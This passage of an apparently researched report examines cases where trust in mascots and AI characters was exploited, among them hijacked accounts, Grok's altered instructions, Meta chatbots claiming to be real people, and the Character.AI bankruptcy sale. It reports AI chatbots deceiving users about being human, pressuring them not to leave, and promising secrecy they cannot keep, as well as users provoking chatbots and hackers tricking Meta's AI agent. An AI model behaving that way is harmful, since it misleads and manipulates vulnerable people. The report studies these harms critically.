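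A better comparison would look at thefts by the same thieves using the same method. ZachXBT links the McDonald's and Ayrey hijackings to a series that hit at least nine accounts and took about $3.5 million, and accuses a former professional player of the video game *Fortnite* of being behind it. This is an investigator's accusation, not a court's finding. According to The Defiant's report on the accusation, the tokens' branding matched the owner of each account.

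If these figures are right, Ayrey's account produced about 62% of the money, McDonald's about 20%, and all the others together the remaining 18%, or about $630,000. The others included accounts belonging to the singer Usher, a Japanese aquarium, and the owner of Kabosu, the much-loved dog from the "Doge" meme. The low takings from Kabosu's account suggest that affection was not the main source of profit. Ayrey's followers probably differed in that many already traded memecoins. The accounts also differed in size and in how long the hijackers held them, so the comparison is rough.

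The McDonald's and Microsoft hijackers each controlled a famous company's account and still put a character on the token, so they evidently thought the character would help. It might have helped by making the token look official or by giving people a joke to share, neither of which requires much fondness for the character.

Clippy makes this explanation more plausible. *Hackers hijacked Microsoft's X account for a scam* (Fadilpašić, 2026) calls him "everyone's least-favorite tech mascot", and people can recognise a character at once without wanting to obey him. But a promise to bring Clippy back only works on people who want him back, and years of mockery can turn into nostalgia. *Microsoft’s X Account Hijacked in Clippy Crypto Scheme* (Ofonagoro, 2026) presents the case as an abuse of trust in the brand, which is a third possible explanation.

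Affection for Elmo may have done more to make the abusive posts shocking than to make them believable. A bank's verified account with 650,000 followers would have reached as many people with the same abuse, but the posts would have contrasted less with its usual ones. The sharper contrast in Elmo's case probably drew more attention to the posts and upset more people. It also made a hijacking the obvious explanation, which would have protected followers if the next post had asked them for money.

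The McDonald's case comes closest to a natural experiment, because the hijackers promoted the same token on the same day through the brand's account and an executive's. But researchers can't compare the two audiences, because the blockchain records only which wallet bought the token and when, not which posts the buyer had read. Even if they knew which posts each buyer had read, the comparison would mostly show the difference between a company and an employee, since Grimace appeared in both campaigns.

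On this evidence, a hijacking can do serious damage even if followers feel no affection for the account, and reach alone doesn't guarantee a large profit. Affection may still have increased some of the losses. Measuring its effect would require comparing hijacked accounts that had similar audiences and authority and posted the same false message, but whose followers liked them to different degrees.

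### Whose hijackings become cases

News reports reliably show that a hijacking happened, how quickly the owner responded and, when the thief used cryptocurrency, roughly how much money moved. But they are a poor sample of all hijackings because reporters choose to cover famous victims.

Most victims are little known. In September 2026, the Justice Department and X were looking for the people behind an attempted attack on hundreds of thousands of X users, according to *DOJ, X hunt hackers targeting hundreds of thousands of users* (Williams, 2026). In June, hackers were still tricking Meta's AI chatbot into giving them control of Instagram profiles, according to *Hackers continue to exploit Meta’s AI agents* (Hutchinson, 2026). An owner could therefore lose a persona through the platform's mistake alone. If the owner was a small puppet theatre with 900 followers, the case would probably never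 appear in a list like the one above.

This could bias the evidence in either direction. Famous accounts reach more people, so attacks on them may cause unusually large losses. But staff, journalists and devoted fans also watch these accounts, which may shorten an attack. A smaller character's audience might keep receiving false messages for weeks.

Obvious attacks are also easier to find. Elmo's hijacker posted blatant abuse, and the memecoin thieves needed as many people as possible to see their posts. If someone quietly changed one donation link on a mascot's profile, there might be no screenshots of it. A cryptocurrency theft also leaves a public trail of payments, but an outside investigator has no such trail to follow when someone sends a secret to a hijacked account.

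X and Meta could fill some of these gaps because they have records of who saw a hijacked account's posts and who clicked on its links, including for hijackings that never made the news. They could compare hijackings of similar size and check whether followers who often replied to a character before the attack were more likely to click during it. Frequent replies are only a rough sign of affection. Keen followers may also click on more links from everyone, so the companies would need to check how often the same people clicked on scams from accounts they didn't care about.

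## Character chatbots altered, provoked or impersonated

A chatbot's character can change without a stolen password if its own company edits its instructions or users provoke it into replies its makers never intended. Anyone with the right tool can also build a chatbot that impersonates a real person. Most recorded cases embarrassed the operator, and there is little sign that people believed the character. The worst harm came from a private chat with a character that nobody had tampered with.

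### Grok

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. People can talk to it privately, and it also has an account on X that replies publicly to users who mention it, much like a mascot account with no human writers.

On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a conspiracy theory, in answers to unrelated questions. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reports that this lasted a few hours and that Grok gave such an answer to a baseball podcast that had asked about a player's statistics. xAI said the next day that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's instructions at about 3:15 am Pacific time, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic.

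xAI admitted that the change had bypassed its review process, in a statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). The company promised checks to stop employees from editing the instructions without review. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that xAI didn't say what had happened to the people responsible.

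If xAI's account is right, an insider compromised Grok. But outsiders can't easily confirm that account, and a company has an obvious reason to call an embarrassing decision unauthorised. xAI had given the same explanation for an incident in February, as The Decoder (2025) points out. This time it also published Grok's instructions.

Over the holiday weekend of 4 July 2025, xAI added an instruction for Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) links these posts to the new instruction. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI apologized and blamed an update containing old code that had made Grok susceptible to the views in other users' posts, including extremist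 ones. Both changes may have contributed.

Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* reports that the faulty code was live for 16 hours. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) reported at the time that xAI had begun deleting the posts and said it was now blocking hate speech before Grok posted it. xAI also froze the public account that evening, but people could still talk to Grok in private. This made sense if the fault affected only the public replies, but a company that cared mainly about embarrassment would have done the same.

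It is unknown how many people read the posts in either month. The documented harm was the abuse itself and some diplomatic trouble. Turkey blocked some of Grok's content after the chatbot insulted President Erdoğan, and the European Commission became involved over its comments about Polish politicians, according to Maginative (2025). No one is recorded as having changed their mind because of Grok, though such a change would be hard to detect.

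Some people may have liked the new Grok because they already held such views. In July, US lawmakers asked xAI about a possible "conspiracy" version in which antisemitic comments would be "a feature rather than a bug", according to the Office of Senator Hickenlooper's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025). They also asked which of the checks promised in May xAI had introduced.

The May fault was easy to spot because Grok brought up South Africa when nobody had asked about it. Gizmodo called the episode "sometimes hilarious". If the change had affected only people who asked about South Africa, far fewer would have seen it, and they would have wanted an answer.

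### Darth Vader and Tay

Two days after Grok's May episode, Epic Games added a talking Darth Vader to the video game *Fortnite*. The character was licensed and had an official voice. The Walt Disney Company announced that Epic had worked with Disney and the family of James Earl Jones, the late actor who voiced Vader in the *Star Wars* films.

Players got Fortnite's AI Darth Vader to swear almost at once. Epic said it had fixed this within 30 minutes, according to GamesRadar+'s *Fortnite adds a generative AI Darth Vader*. PinkNews' *Fortnite issues fix after players make AI-powered Darth Vader use homophobic slurs* (2025) reports that clips on social media also showed Vader making offensive remarks about LGBTQ+ people, and that Epic announced further fixes.

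Nobody had taken over the character or edited his instructions. A player who provoked Vader knew why he had sworn, and people who watched the clip could usually guess. It probably also helped that Vader is a villain, since few people look to him for moral guidance. The remarks could still offend people. The most formal complaint, from the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, was about the use of AI to voice Vader, so it would have applied whatever he said.

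Something similar happened in 2016 to Microsoft's Tay, a chatbot that imitated a young American woman on Twitter. Users got Tay to post racist and pro-Nazi messages, and Microsoft took it offline within a day and apologised. Tay's posts were public, so the harm reached people who hadn't provoked it. But Tay was online too briefly to build up trust. Vader has been familiar to audiences for decades, so his case is the better test of whether a well-known character's misbehaviour misleads people, and there is no sign that it did.

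### Chatbots of real people

In October 2024, Drew Crecente received an automatic alert about his daughter Jennifer Ann, whose ex-boyfriend had murdered her in 2006. Loh reports in *A girl murdered in 2006 was just revived as an AI chatbot* that someone had used her name to make a chatbot on Character.AI without the family's consent. According to NDTV, a screenshot of the profile, which no longer exists, shows that several users had talked to the chatbot.

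The chatbot harmed Jennifer's father whether or not anyone believed it. Users who had never heard of her had no existing trust in her for an impostor to exploit.

Fans of a living celebrity do have such trust. In August 2025, Reuters' *Meta created flirty chatbots of Taylor Swift, other celebrities without permission* described dozens of chatbots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp that posed as Swift, Scarlett Johansson and other stars. During several weeks of tests, the bots often insisted they were the real artists. They routinely made sexual advances and often invited the tester to meet them.

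Meta's rules ban "direct impersonation", but a spokesman said that celebrity characters were acceptable if the company had labelled them as parodies. Some had no label. Even a labelled bot can mislead users by insisting that it is the real Taylor Swift, because a user in doubt may trust a direct answer more than a label on its profile.

Users had made many of these chatbots with Meta's tool, but a product leader at Meta had made at least three, including two of Swift. Meta had a rule against impersonation, but described the employee's chatbots as product testing.

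People had interacted with this employee's chatbots more than 10 million times. If each user had 50 interactions, that would be 200,000 people. The total includes interactions with invented characters such as "Lisa @ The Library", and Swift's share is unknown. Meta removed the employee's bots soon after Reuters began testing them, and deleted about a dozen of the celebrity bots shortly before the story appeared.

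Reuters found no fan who had accepted an invitation. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the head of SAG-AFTRA, worried that obsessive fans might become attached to a chatbot that claims to be a star, when stalkers already endanger performers. A fan's misplaced trust might then harm the celebrity, who never wrote to the fan.

### Big sis Billie

Thongbue Wongbandue, known as Bue, accepted a Meta chatbot's invitation to New York. He was a 76-year-old former chef in New Jersey who had had a stroke in 2017 and had recently become confused. His family shared his messages with Reuters, and Horwitz (2025) reports the case in *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*.

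The chatbot Big sis Billie began as Billie, an AI character that Meta introduced in the autumn of 2023 as a supportive older sister with the face of the model Kendall Jenner. Billie was one of 28 such characters, which Meta deleted less than a year later. But the company kept a version of Billie on Facebook Messenger, with a different woman's face and the same opening message.

Bue's first message was the single letter "T". He first addressed Billie as his sister, and told it about his stroke and his confusion. The chatbot claimed to have feelings beyond sisterly love and proposed that they meet. Bue suggested taking things more slowly and repeatedly asked whether Billie was real. The chatbot assured him that it was and gave him an address in New York. On the evening of 25 March 2025, he hurried to catch a train, fell near a car park and injured his head and neck. He died three days later.

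Bue tried to check whether Billie was real by asking the character itself. The letters "AI" appeared in small type under Billie's name, and a notice at the top identified the messages as AI-generated, but the chatbot's first few texts pushed this notice out of view. However, the profile picture also had a blue check mark next to it, which Meta uses to show that a profile is authentic.

His family didn't know he believed Billie was a real person, so they couldn't correct him. His wife thought a scammer was luring him to the city to rob him. She tried to talk him out of the trip, distracted him with errands and hid his phone, and the family called the police. They didn't read the chat until the day after his fall, when his daughter immediately recognised that Billie was an AI. If the messages had appeared under a public post, a stranger might have told him so within minutes.

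Nobody seems to have wanted Bue to make the journey. The chatbot was doing roughly what Meta allowed, since the company's internal standards didn't bar bots from claiming to be real people or suggesting meetings. Current and former employees told Horwitz that the policies reflected Meta's emphasis on engagement. If they are right, the flirting was close to operator manipulation, but it was meant to keep people chatting.

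This is less clearly a case of trust capital, which accumulates over time, because the whole transcript is only about a thousand words long. Horwitz couldn't establish how Bue first came across Billie, so there is no evidence that he knew the earlier version or cared about Jenner. His trust seems to have come mostly from his illness and from his belief that he was writing to a woman. The case shows that a character can do grave harm after a very short acquaintance, but not how much more harm a long one would add.

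Meta declined to comment on the death. After questions from Reuters, it removed the passages in its standards that allowed romantic chats with children but kept those that allowed them with adults. Four months after Bue died, Billie was still flirting with users and invited a reporter to a real rooftop bar. New York has since required regular reminders that a chatbot isn't human, but a chat as short as Bue's might include only the first.

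### Toys

AI toys bring a character chatbot into a child's bedroom, where often nobody else is listening. The closest thing to a recorded hijacking of such a toy is a demonstration from 2026. TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026) reports that Sammy Azdoufal, a security researcher working with *The Verge*, could reach what appeared to be the entire active fleet of 68,000 Eiliko robots. He had access to 13 million conversations, or about 190 per robot, and to the profiles the service had compiled of its users, including more than 31,000 children.

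Azdoufal could also alter the robots' behaviour, which he demonstrated on one that a reporter had bought. The robot got the reporter's name wrong, made up a car crash that had killed the reporter's parents, and insisted that the Earth is flat. When the reporter cited a teacher, it replied that the teacher was wrong and that it had "verified" this itself. In a later test it gave sexually explicit commands. Some safeguards held, and the robot still warned against getting into a stranger's car.

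The reporter knew about the test, so it shows what an intruder could make the toy say, but not whether a child would believe it. A child who doubts a toy will probably ask an adult, but the altered robot argued against doing so.

According to Azdoufal, an attacker could have made similar changes to every robot at once. A hijacked mascot account also reaches its whole audience at once, but its followers can see one another's reactions, whereas each family would hear a robot's false message separately. Parents might take longer to notice a toy that asked a child where the family kept its money than one that shouted obscenities.

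The stored conversations were dangerous even if nobody altered the robots. One profile described a 52-year-old customer service worker who felt isolated and had difficulty trusting her family. A scammer could use those details to choose her as a target and decide how to approach her. When the reporter asked whether the robot shared what it heard, it answered, "Your secrets are safe with me," but Azdoufal had the full transcript within minutes. Energize Lab would not answer questions about the exposed data.

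Most other problems with AI toys have not involved an intruder. The consumer group PIRG tested several of these toys for *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025). According to a passage quoted by FlowingData (2025), one toy discussed sexual topics at length, and two sometimes discouraged the testers from leaving. Discouraging users from leaving resembles the emotional pressure that De Freitas reports in companion apps for adults.

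A year later, NBC News found that a plush cat sold for children as young as three would describe massacres and gang rape, as Tangermann (2026) reports in *AI-Powered “Safe Roleplay” Plushie for Kids Pulled From Shelves*. In Britain, a plush bunny for toddlers gave sexualised answers and was one of at least 28 AI toys on sale with no evidence of safety testing, according to Mortimer (2026) in *UK Government, Amazon and eBay Investigate AI Chatbot Toy Bunny*. Adult testers elicited these answers, so the findings don't show how often children hear such things, but a toddler is less able than a tester to tell that the toy has malfunctioned.

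Shops acted on some of these findings. Walmart, Target and Macy's agreed to stop selling the cat online. More than 150 organisations and experts then wrote to Amazon and eBay. By early December 2026, Amazon had removed toys from at least eight brands, according to the campaign group Fairplay in Giella (2026), *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns*. Amazon now requires brands to get approval before they sell AI toys. AI companions for adults remained on sale, and the removals did not affect toys that children already had.

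### Borrowed trust without a character

Criminals can also exploit trust in an AI product without using a character. ChatGPT, Grok and Claude let users publish a conversation as a page on the company's own website. In December 2025, a Mac user searched for advice on freeing disk space and found such pages from ChatGPT and Grok near the top of the results. Criminals had prepared the pages, and following the advice installed software that steals data, according to Huntress' *The AI Attack Surface*. In July 2026, a similar campaign that began with a page on Claude's website hit more than 29 organisations. Anthropic removed the page, but related incidents continued in August.

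These pages may stay up for only hours or days. The victim reads a stranger's material once, so there is no relationship to exploit. Victims trusted the web address, the brand and some plausible advice, which is the kind of trust transfer that Stewart and Zhang studied. Some ran unfamiliar commands on their own computers, which is riskier than clicking a link in a mascot's post, so people can evidently follow a dangerous request without being fond of its source. The number of people who saw the pages and ignored them is unknown.

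Criminals still thought Grok's name would make their instructions more convincing five months after the chatbot was widely mocked for praising Hitler. They may have been right, because people who ridicule a chatbot's political statements can still trust its advice about disk space.

### Trust or embarrassment?

Most of these cases offer little evidence that people trusted a character because they had come to know it.

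| Case | Who changed the character | How long it lasted | Where people met it | Sign that anyone believed or obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, May 2025 | An insider, by xAI's account | A few hours | In public | None |
| Grok, July 2025 | xAI, through an update | 16 hours | Mostly in public | None |
| Tay, 2016 | Users | Less than a day | In public | None |
| Darth Vader, May 2025 | Players | About 30 minutes for the swearing | In the game and in public clips | None |
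| Jennifer Ann Crecente, 2024 | An impostor | Unknown | In private | None |
| Meta's celebrity chatbots, 2025 | Impostors, including an employee | Unknown | In private | Unclear, despite millions of interactions |
| Big sis Billie, 2025 | Nobody | Still active four months after the death | In private | One man set out to meet it |
| Eiliko, 2026 | A researcher | Only during the tests | In private | Not tested |
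| Shared conversations, 2025–26 | No character involved | Hours or days per page | On public web pages | Victims followed the instructions |

Ridicule probably protected people in the public cases, because anyone inclined to take "MechaHitler" seriously could see thousands of others mocking or condemning it. This protection works only when a claim looks absurd to readers. The shared conversations could do harm even though they were public, because their advice about disk space didn't look absurd.

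Private chats have no onlookers, but the private cases also differ from the public ones in other ways. Billie's central false claim, that it was a real woman, was far more believable than anything Grok posted in July, and Bue was unusually vulnerable. Privacy may therefore explain only part of the difference. Researchers could test its effect fairly with Grok, because the same character talks both in public and in private. They could show volunteers the same harmless falsehood either in a public reply, with other people's comments underneath, or in a private chat, and compare how many believed it.

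Private cases are also much less likely to come to light. Bue's family read his messages because he was on life support and they wanted to know whom he had been going to see. If he had caught his train, found nobody waiting and come home embarrassed, he might never have told anyone.

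## Companion AIs after updates, leaks and a sale

Several companion AIs have kept their names through an update, a change of model or, most recently, a bankruptcy sale. Users' reactions give some idea of how much they had at stake. These events are only rough natural experiments, because users weren't randomly assigned to them and researchers mostly heard from people upset enough to complain.

### Replika without the romance

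In February 2023, Luka, which runs the companion app Replika, stopped the app's characters from taking part in erotic role-play. Companions that had flirted with users for months began to change the subject. Many users wrote on Reddit that they were grieving, and moderators of the main Replika forum there posted links to suicide-prevention services. In late March, Luka restored the old behaviour for people who had joined before February.

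Julian De Freitas and colleagues studied the episode in *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI*. They analysed what users posted around the time of the change, then ran experiments to test whether such a change could cause the reactions they had seen. People who thought the companion was no longer the same individual were more likely to mourn it and to value the new version less than the old one. Users also expected to mourn the loss of their companion more than the loss of other products.

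The posts overstate how common this grief was, since users who didn't mind the update had little reason to write about it. The experiments partly correct for this because the researchers controlled what people saw. But someone reacting to a change in a study has much less to lose than someone who has talked to the same character every night for two years.

Luka was the lawful operator throughout, and many people would consider removing sexual content a safety measure. The change still hurt some of the people who relied on the character most. A company that wants to make a companion less engaging therefore has to consider the users who are already attached, as well as those who join later.

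### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI doesn't sell ChatGPT mainly as a companion, and in the survey described earlier, its users placed it below every human relationship. Yet when the company replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, some users protested as if they had lost a friend and complained that the new model was cold. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

OpenAI finally retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. With hundreds of millions of people using ChatGPT, even that share could mean hundreds of thousands of users, a group that a survey average can easily hide.

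The case also qualifies Borges and Gill's argument that an operator can replace a model and keep the persona. ChatGPT kept its name and its place in people's daily lives, but for some users the character was gone, because they knew it by how it wrote. A new owner or a hijacker who wanted to keep their trust would have to reproduce that writing style closely.

The Replika and GPT-4o cases don't show how well users attached to an AI character can detect a hidden change. OpenAI had announced the new model, and Replika users could easily notice that a character refused to flirt. To test this fairly, a company would have to replace the model for a random group of users without telling them and record who noticed, and users might reasonably object to that.

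### Grief and obedience

Distress at a character's loss is a marker of attachment, so these reactions are good evidence that some users were attached. A shutdown produces similar distress. Nguyen and colleagues cite research on the closure of the companion app Soulmate, whose users described losing a relationship and in some cases reported anxiety and trouble sleeping. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* lists this vulnerability to a company's decision to end a product as one such trait. A company can cause this harm without malice, for example by running out of money.

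Grief is much weaker evidence of obedience. The users who mourned Replika's old personality objected to the new one and argued with Luka, and many blamed the company while defending the character. Such users might still do whatever the character asks, or they might love it and ignore its advice. To find out, researchers would have needed to record how users responded to the character's suggestions before the change, then compare those who grieved with those who didn't.

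People grieving a lost character are more likely to comply with a request if doing so might bring the character back. When OpenAI restored GPT-4o only for subscribers, some people had a reason to pay. That wasn't necessarily manipulation, since an old model costs money to run. But a less scrupulous operator could threaten to take a character away and charge users to keep it, without making the character say anything false.

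The protests also give a new owner a reason to avoid visible changes. If users punish a change in the character's voice but can't see a change in who reads their messages, a cautious buyer will keep the voice and change how the stored messages are used, so users' sensitivity to the character's manner would not protect their secrets.

### Leaked chats

In a leak, an intruder can take what people have confided to a companion without changing its character, so even the user who knows it best would notice no difference.

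In the autumn of 2024, a hacker stole data from Muah.ai, a site where people create AI girlfriends and other companions. According to the breach-notification service Have I Been Pwned, the data included about 1.9 million email addresses and users' prompts. Many of the prompts were sexual, and some described the abuse of children. Some of the email addresses contained people's real names or were work addresses.

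According to Malwarebytes, extortionists then contacted IT workers whose details were in the data and demanded access to their employers' computer systems. A work password may be the most valuable thing a victim can give these criminals, so the loss could fall on a company whose staff never discussed their companions at work. It is unknown how many people received these demands or gave in, and victims have strong reasons to keep quiet about both.

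In 2025, researchers at Cybernews found an unprotected server belonging to the company behind two other companion apps, Chattee Chat and GiMe Chat. It exposed more than 43 million messages and over 600,000 images and videos from about 400,000 users, an average of over 100 messages per user. It is unknown whether criminals copied the data before the company closed the server.

These numbers measure how much people disclose to companions, but not how much of it they disclose because they trust the character. A man may type a fantasy into an app on his first evening, before he has any relationship with the character, because he assumes that nobody else will read it. He would then be trusting the app to keep his prompts private, as he might trust a plain search box. The stolen prompts are dangerous whether users trusted the character or only the app's privacy.

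### The sale of Character.AI

On 12 October 2026, the company behind Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets an American company keep operating while it reorganises or sells itself. The chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds" (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*). Families had sued the company, claiming that their teenage children had harmed themselves or died by suicide after using its chatbots. The company said it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, as The News International (2026) reported.

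In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company told users that it would close the platform if no acceptable buyer wanted to keep it running. Users could keep their characters only if a buyer took over, whoever that was.

#### An unknown bidder

Backers registered the eventual winner, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, in Delaware on 13 November, after Character.AI had filed for bankruptcy. The next day, Character.AI chose it to make the opening bid of $10 million in cash plus the assumption of some of the company's liabilities. Character.AI then asked the court to keep the backers' identity confidential, arguing that disclosure could reveal their investment strategy, according to *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026).

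*Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the judge would approve the opening bid only if the bidder was named, and Character.AI then identified it as Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. For about ten days, millions of people had not known who might take over what they had confided. Customers often don't know which investors are buying a company, but few companies hold their customers' accounts of self-harm.

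#### What the states objected to

A coalition of attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia opposed the sale. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026), more than 21 million US accounts are affected, including more than 2.1 million that belong to minors. In some of the chats, users told "therapist" and "physician" characters about eating disorders or suicidal thoughts. The company links each chat to a profile and an IP address, which can reveal a user's rough location, and keeps risk scores for users it has flagged.

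The larger count comes from the company's own records, which Kentucky cited in a lawsuit against it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). It counts accounts, so it may include several that belong to one person and others whose owners left years ago. The smaller count covers accounts whose owners said they were under 18 (Rijo, *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats*, 2026). It therefore leaves out children who claimed to be adults.

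Children had a growing incentive to make that claim. Giella recounts in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that Character.AI stopped letting under-18s have open-ended conversations with its chatbots in 2025. A 15-year-old who missed her favourite character could have tried to open a new account with a different birthday. It is unclear how many children did so and how many the company caught.

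The states objected mainly to the terms of the November contract, under which the buyer would not have to follow Character.AI's privacy policies or honour requests to delete data, and could resell the data. Character.AI's promises in the contract about users' consent and age checks would expire on the day the sale closed (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*). The contract also required a court order that let the chats move without anyone's further consent and freed the buyer from liability for earlier conversations.

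Character.AI had told users in its privacy policy, "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration." The states quote this line in their objection, according to Constantin (2026) in *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say*. They argue that bankruptcy doesn't release the company from such promises or from the laws on sensitive data.

Most users don't read privacy policies, but they do read what their characters tell them. When consumer groups tested a Character.AI chatbot that posed as a therapist, it told them, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) takes this quotation from an earlier filing by the states. The Eiliko robot made a similar promise to a reporter. A language model can warmly promise confidentiality, but it has no control over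 the database that holds the conversation or over who buys the company.

#### The auction and the company's reply

The auction took place on 1 December. The next day, in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company named Smirks and Pangs as the winner with a bid of over $32 million, more than three times its opening cash offer. Disney won a separate $20 million licence to some of the company's intellectual property. If Smirks and Pangs doesn't complete the purchase, Immersive Holdings can take its place.

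The company denied that the deal was "a sale of user data to a data buyer". It said Smirks and Pangs would continue to run the platform, and that user information would move with the platform so that people could keep their accounts, characters and chat histories. It also said no under-18 accounts or associated data would go to the buyer. According to the announcement, Smirks and Pangs is committed to the platform's existing safety and privacy standards.

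This is a fair reply to part of the objection. Replika's users grieved when their companions seemed to become different individuals, and a companion that has forgotten two years of conversation might seem just as unfamiliar. Deleting every chat before the sale would protect users' secrets but hurt some of the users. The company could ask adult users which they prefer, but the November contract was meant to avoid any further consent.

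The reply leaves other objections unanswered. A buyer that runs the platform can also mine its data. It is unclear from the announcement whether the final contract requires Smirks and Pangs to follow the old privacy policy, or stops it from selling the platform again next year. The exclusion of under-18 accounts is a real gain for the states, but it may not cover children who registered as adults.

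The exclusion also wouldn't remove what Character.AI's models have already learned from children. Jones points out that models can retain personal information from their training data, and that the company says it trains its models on users' interactions. Smirks and Pangs would receive those models. A stranger could probably extract far less about any one child from them than from a stored chat, though how much is uncertain.

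As of 5 December 2026, the court had not approved either sale, and the hearing was due on 7 and 8 December. If the judge approves the sales, the company expects to complete them around the end of the month.

#### What the buyer would get

The assets and the staff would go in different directions.

| | Smirks and Pangs | Disney |
|---|---|---|
| Winning bid | Over $32 million, of which $24.7 million is cash | $20 million |
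| App, website and brand | Yes | No |
| AI models | Yes | A licence to some of the company's technology |
| Adults' accounts and chats | Yes | No |
| Under-18s' accounts and chats | No, according to Character.AI | No |
| Staff | One required hire under the November contract | Most of the workforce, according to Disney's plans |

According to the Illinois Attorney General, the November contract required Smirks and Pangs to hire only one employee, Character.AI's top lawyer. Smirks and Pangs may well hire others. But if the table is roughly right, a user could talk to the same character in January as in December even though almost everyone behind it had changed. The staff who knew what normal behaviour looked like on the platform, and who had handled its past failures, would be working for Disney.

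The new owner could use the characters and models to speak in familiar voices, and the chat histories to work out what to say to each person. TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* notes that people talk to these characters for weeks or months, and that the company stores every exchange. The risk scores summarize the most troubled users. A responsible owner needs something like these scores to decide whom to help, but a predatory one could use them to choose targets.

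The contract can't list users' habit of confiding as an asset, but that habit may last longest. A user who tells a character about her day every evening will probably do so on the evening after the sale too. She might not have heard of Smirks and Pangs, and the character doesn't need to mention it. Her old chats slowly go out of date, but she would keep adding new ones out of habit.

The auction did not price users' trust separately. The winning bid comes to about $1.70 per adult US account, or less if accounts in other countries are included. The bid also covered models, a brand and a business with heavy losses and many legal problems, so the price of the trust alone could be much lower.

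The trust could be worth more to a criminal. In the simple model above, each victim of a hijacked persona lost an invented $700. At that rate, an owner who defrauded about one in 400 of the adult accounts would recover the purchase price. Nothing suggests that Octave plans any fraud, and an identifiable firm that 42 attorneys general are watching would be foolish to try it. The comparison shows only that a lawful sale can transfer users' trust for much less than those users could lose if the buyer abused it.

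The platform's finances pose a more ordinary danger. If it kept losing $8 million to $9 million a month, its losses would equal the purchase price in about four months. A smaller staff should reduce the losses, but the owner would still need more revenue from the same users, through subscriptions, advertising or longer sessions. Even well-meaning people would be tempted to use the characters to get it.

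### Pressure to stay

Companion app companies already know how to keep users in a conversation longer. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas and colleagues examined 1,200 replies to goodbyes from six popular companion apps, including Character.AI and Replika. More than a third of the replies used emotional pressure. Some made the user feel guilty for leaving or hinted at something they would miss, such as a photograph. Others ignored the goodbye or described the character physically holding the user back. One of the six, a wellness app called Flourish, didn't use these tactics, which suggests that companion apps don't have to.

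The researchers then tested such replies on about 3,300 American adults in controlled chats. The most effective replies increased people's activity after saying goodbye by up to 14 times, depending on the measure. The multiple is large partly because people normally do very little after a goodbye. For example, if someone usually sent one message across ten such conversations, a 14-fold increase would bring the total to 14, which is still fewer than two per conversation.

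The researchers traced people's staying mainly to curiosity and to anger at the attempt to keep them there, which led some to answer back, rather than to enjoyment. De Freitas later gave a different explanation, that users want to look after a companion who seems to need them. Each explanation may be right about different people. A participant who met the chatbot that afternoon may want to know what the photograph shows, while a user of two years may worry that the character will be lonely.

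Some long-term users worry about this even without pressure. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* describes a Replika user who feared for the companion's existence if they could no longer talk to it, and who avoided the companion for a day because they couldn't face the subject. Others wrote that they felt guilty about deleting an account or leaving it idle. An operator who has a character plead with users not to leave can exploit guilt that these users already feel.

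The tactics in the experiments worked on people who barely knew the chatbot, so at least part of the effect doesn't depend on trust capital. Measuring how much harm trust adds would require sending the same manipulative goodbye to new users and to attached ones, because the average doesn't show the difference between them. Staying for a few more messages is also a very small act of obedience. Participants who felt manipulated were more inclined to give up the app, so the tactics can harm the operator too.

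### Deference in donated chats

Nguyen and colleagues describe chats in which some users let the AI decide emotional questions and some lost confidence in their own judgment. This comes closer to obedience than affection does, and it is more worrying if someone else takes over the character, because these users are already asking it what to do.

Signs of this reliance were easy to miss in any single message. At least one of the behaviours the researchers looked for appeared in 63% of the chats, but in only about 10% of the users' turns. The study's evidence on harm is cross-sectional, so it can show reliance and distress in the same chat but not which came first. Distress may lead a person to rely more on a companion, and reliance may also lead to distress.

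The donors were also an unusual group. Of the 303 adult users who took the original survey, 167 agreed to share their conversations. The other 136 may have included many of the people with the most intimate chats, who had the most to lose from a stranger reading them. If so, the donated chats understate how much people confide. They could also overstate how many people rely on companions, because someone who tried Replika only briefly is unlikely to join such a survey. In recent US surveys that the researchers cite, only about one adult in 25 turned to chatbots for company, and one in ten for advice or emotional support.

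The researchers also asked whether software could find these users. Freely available language models detected 12 of the 14 behaviours satisfactorily in at least one configuration, though the result is less certain for behaviours that few users showed. The researchers want companies to use this detection to intervene before reliance becomes harmful. The owner of a large chat archive could use the same method to find the users least likely to question what their character tells them.

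## Trust carried over from familiar characters, brands and media figures

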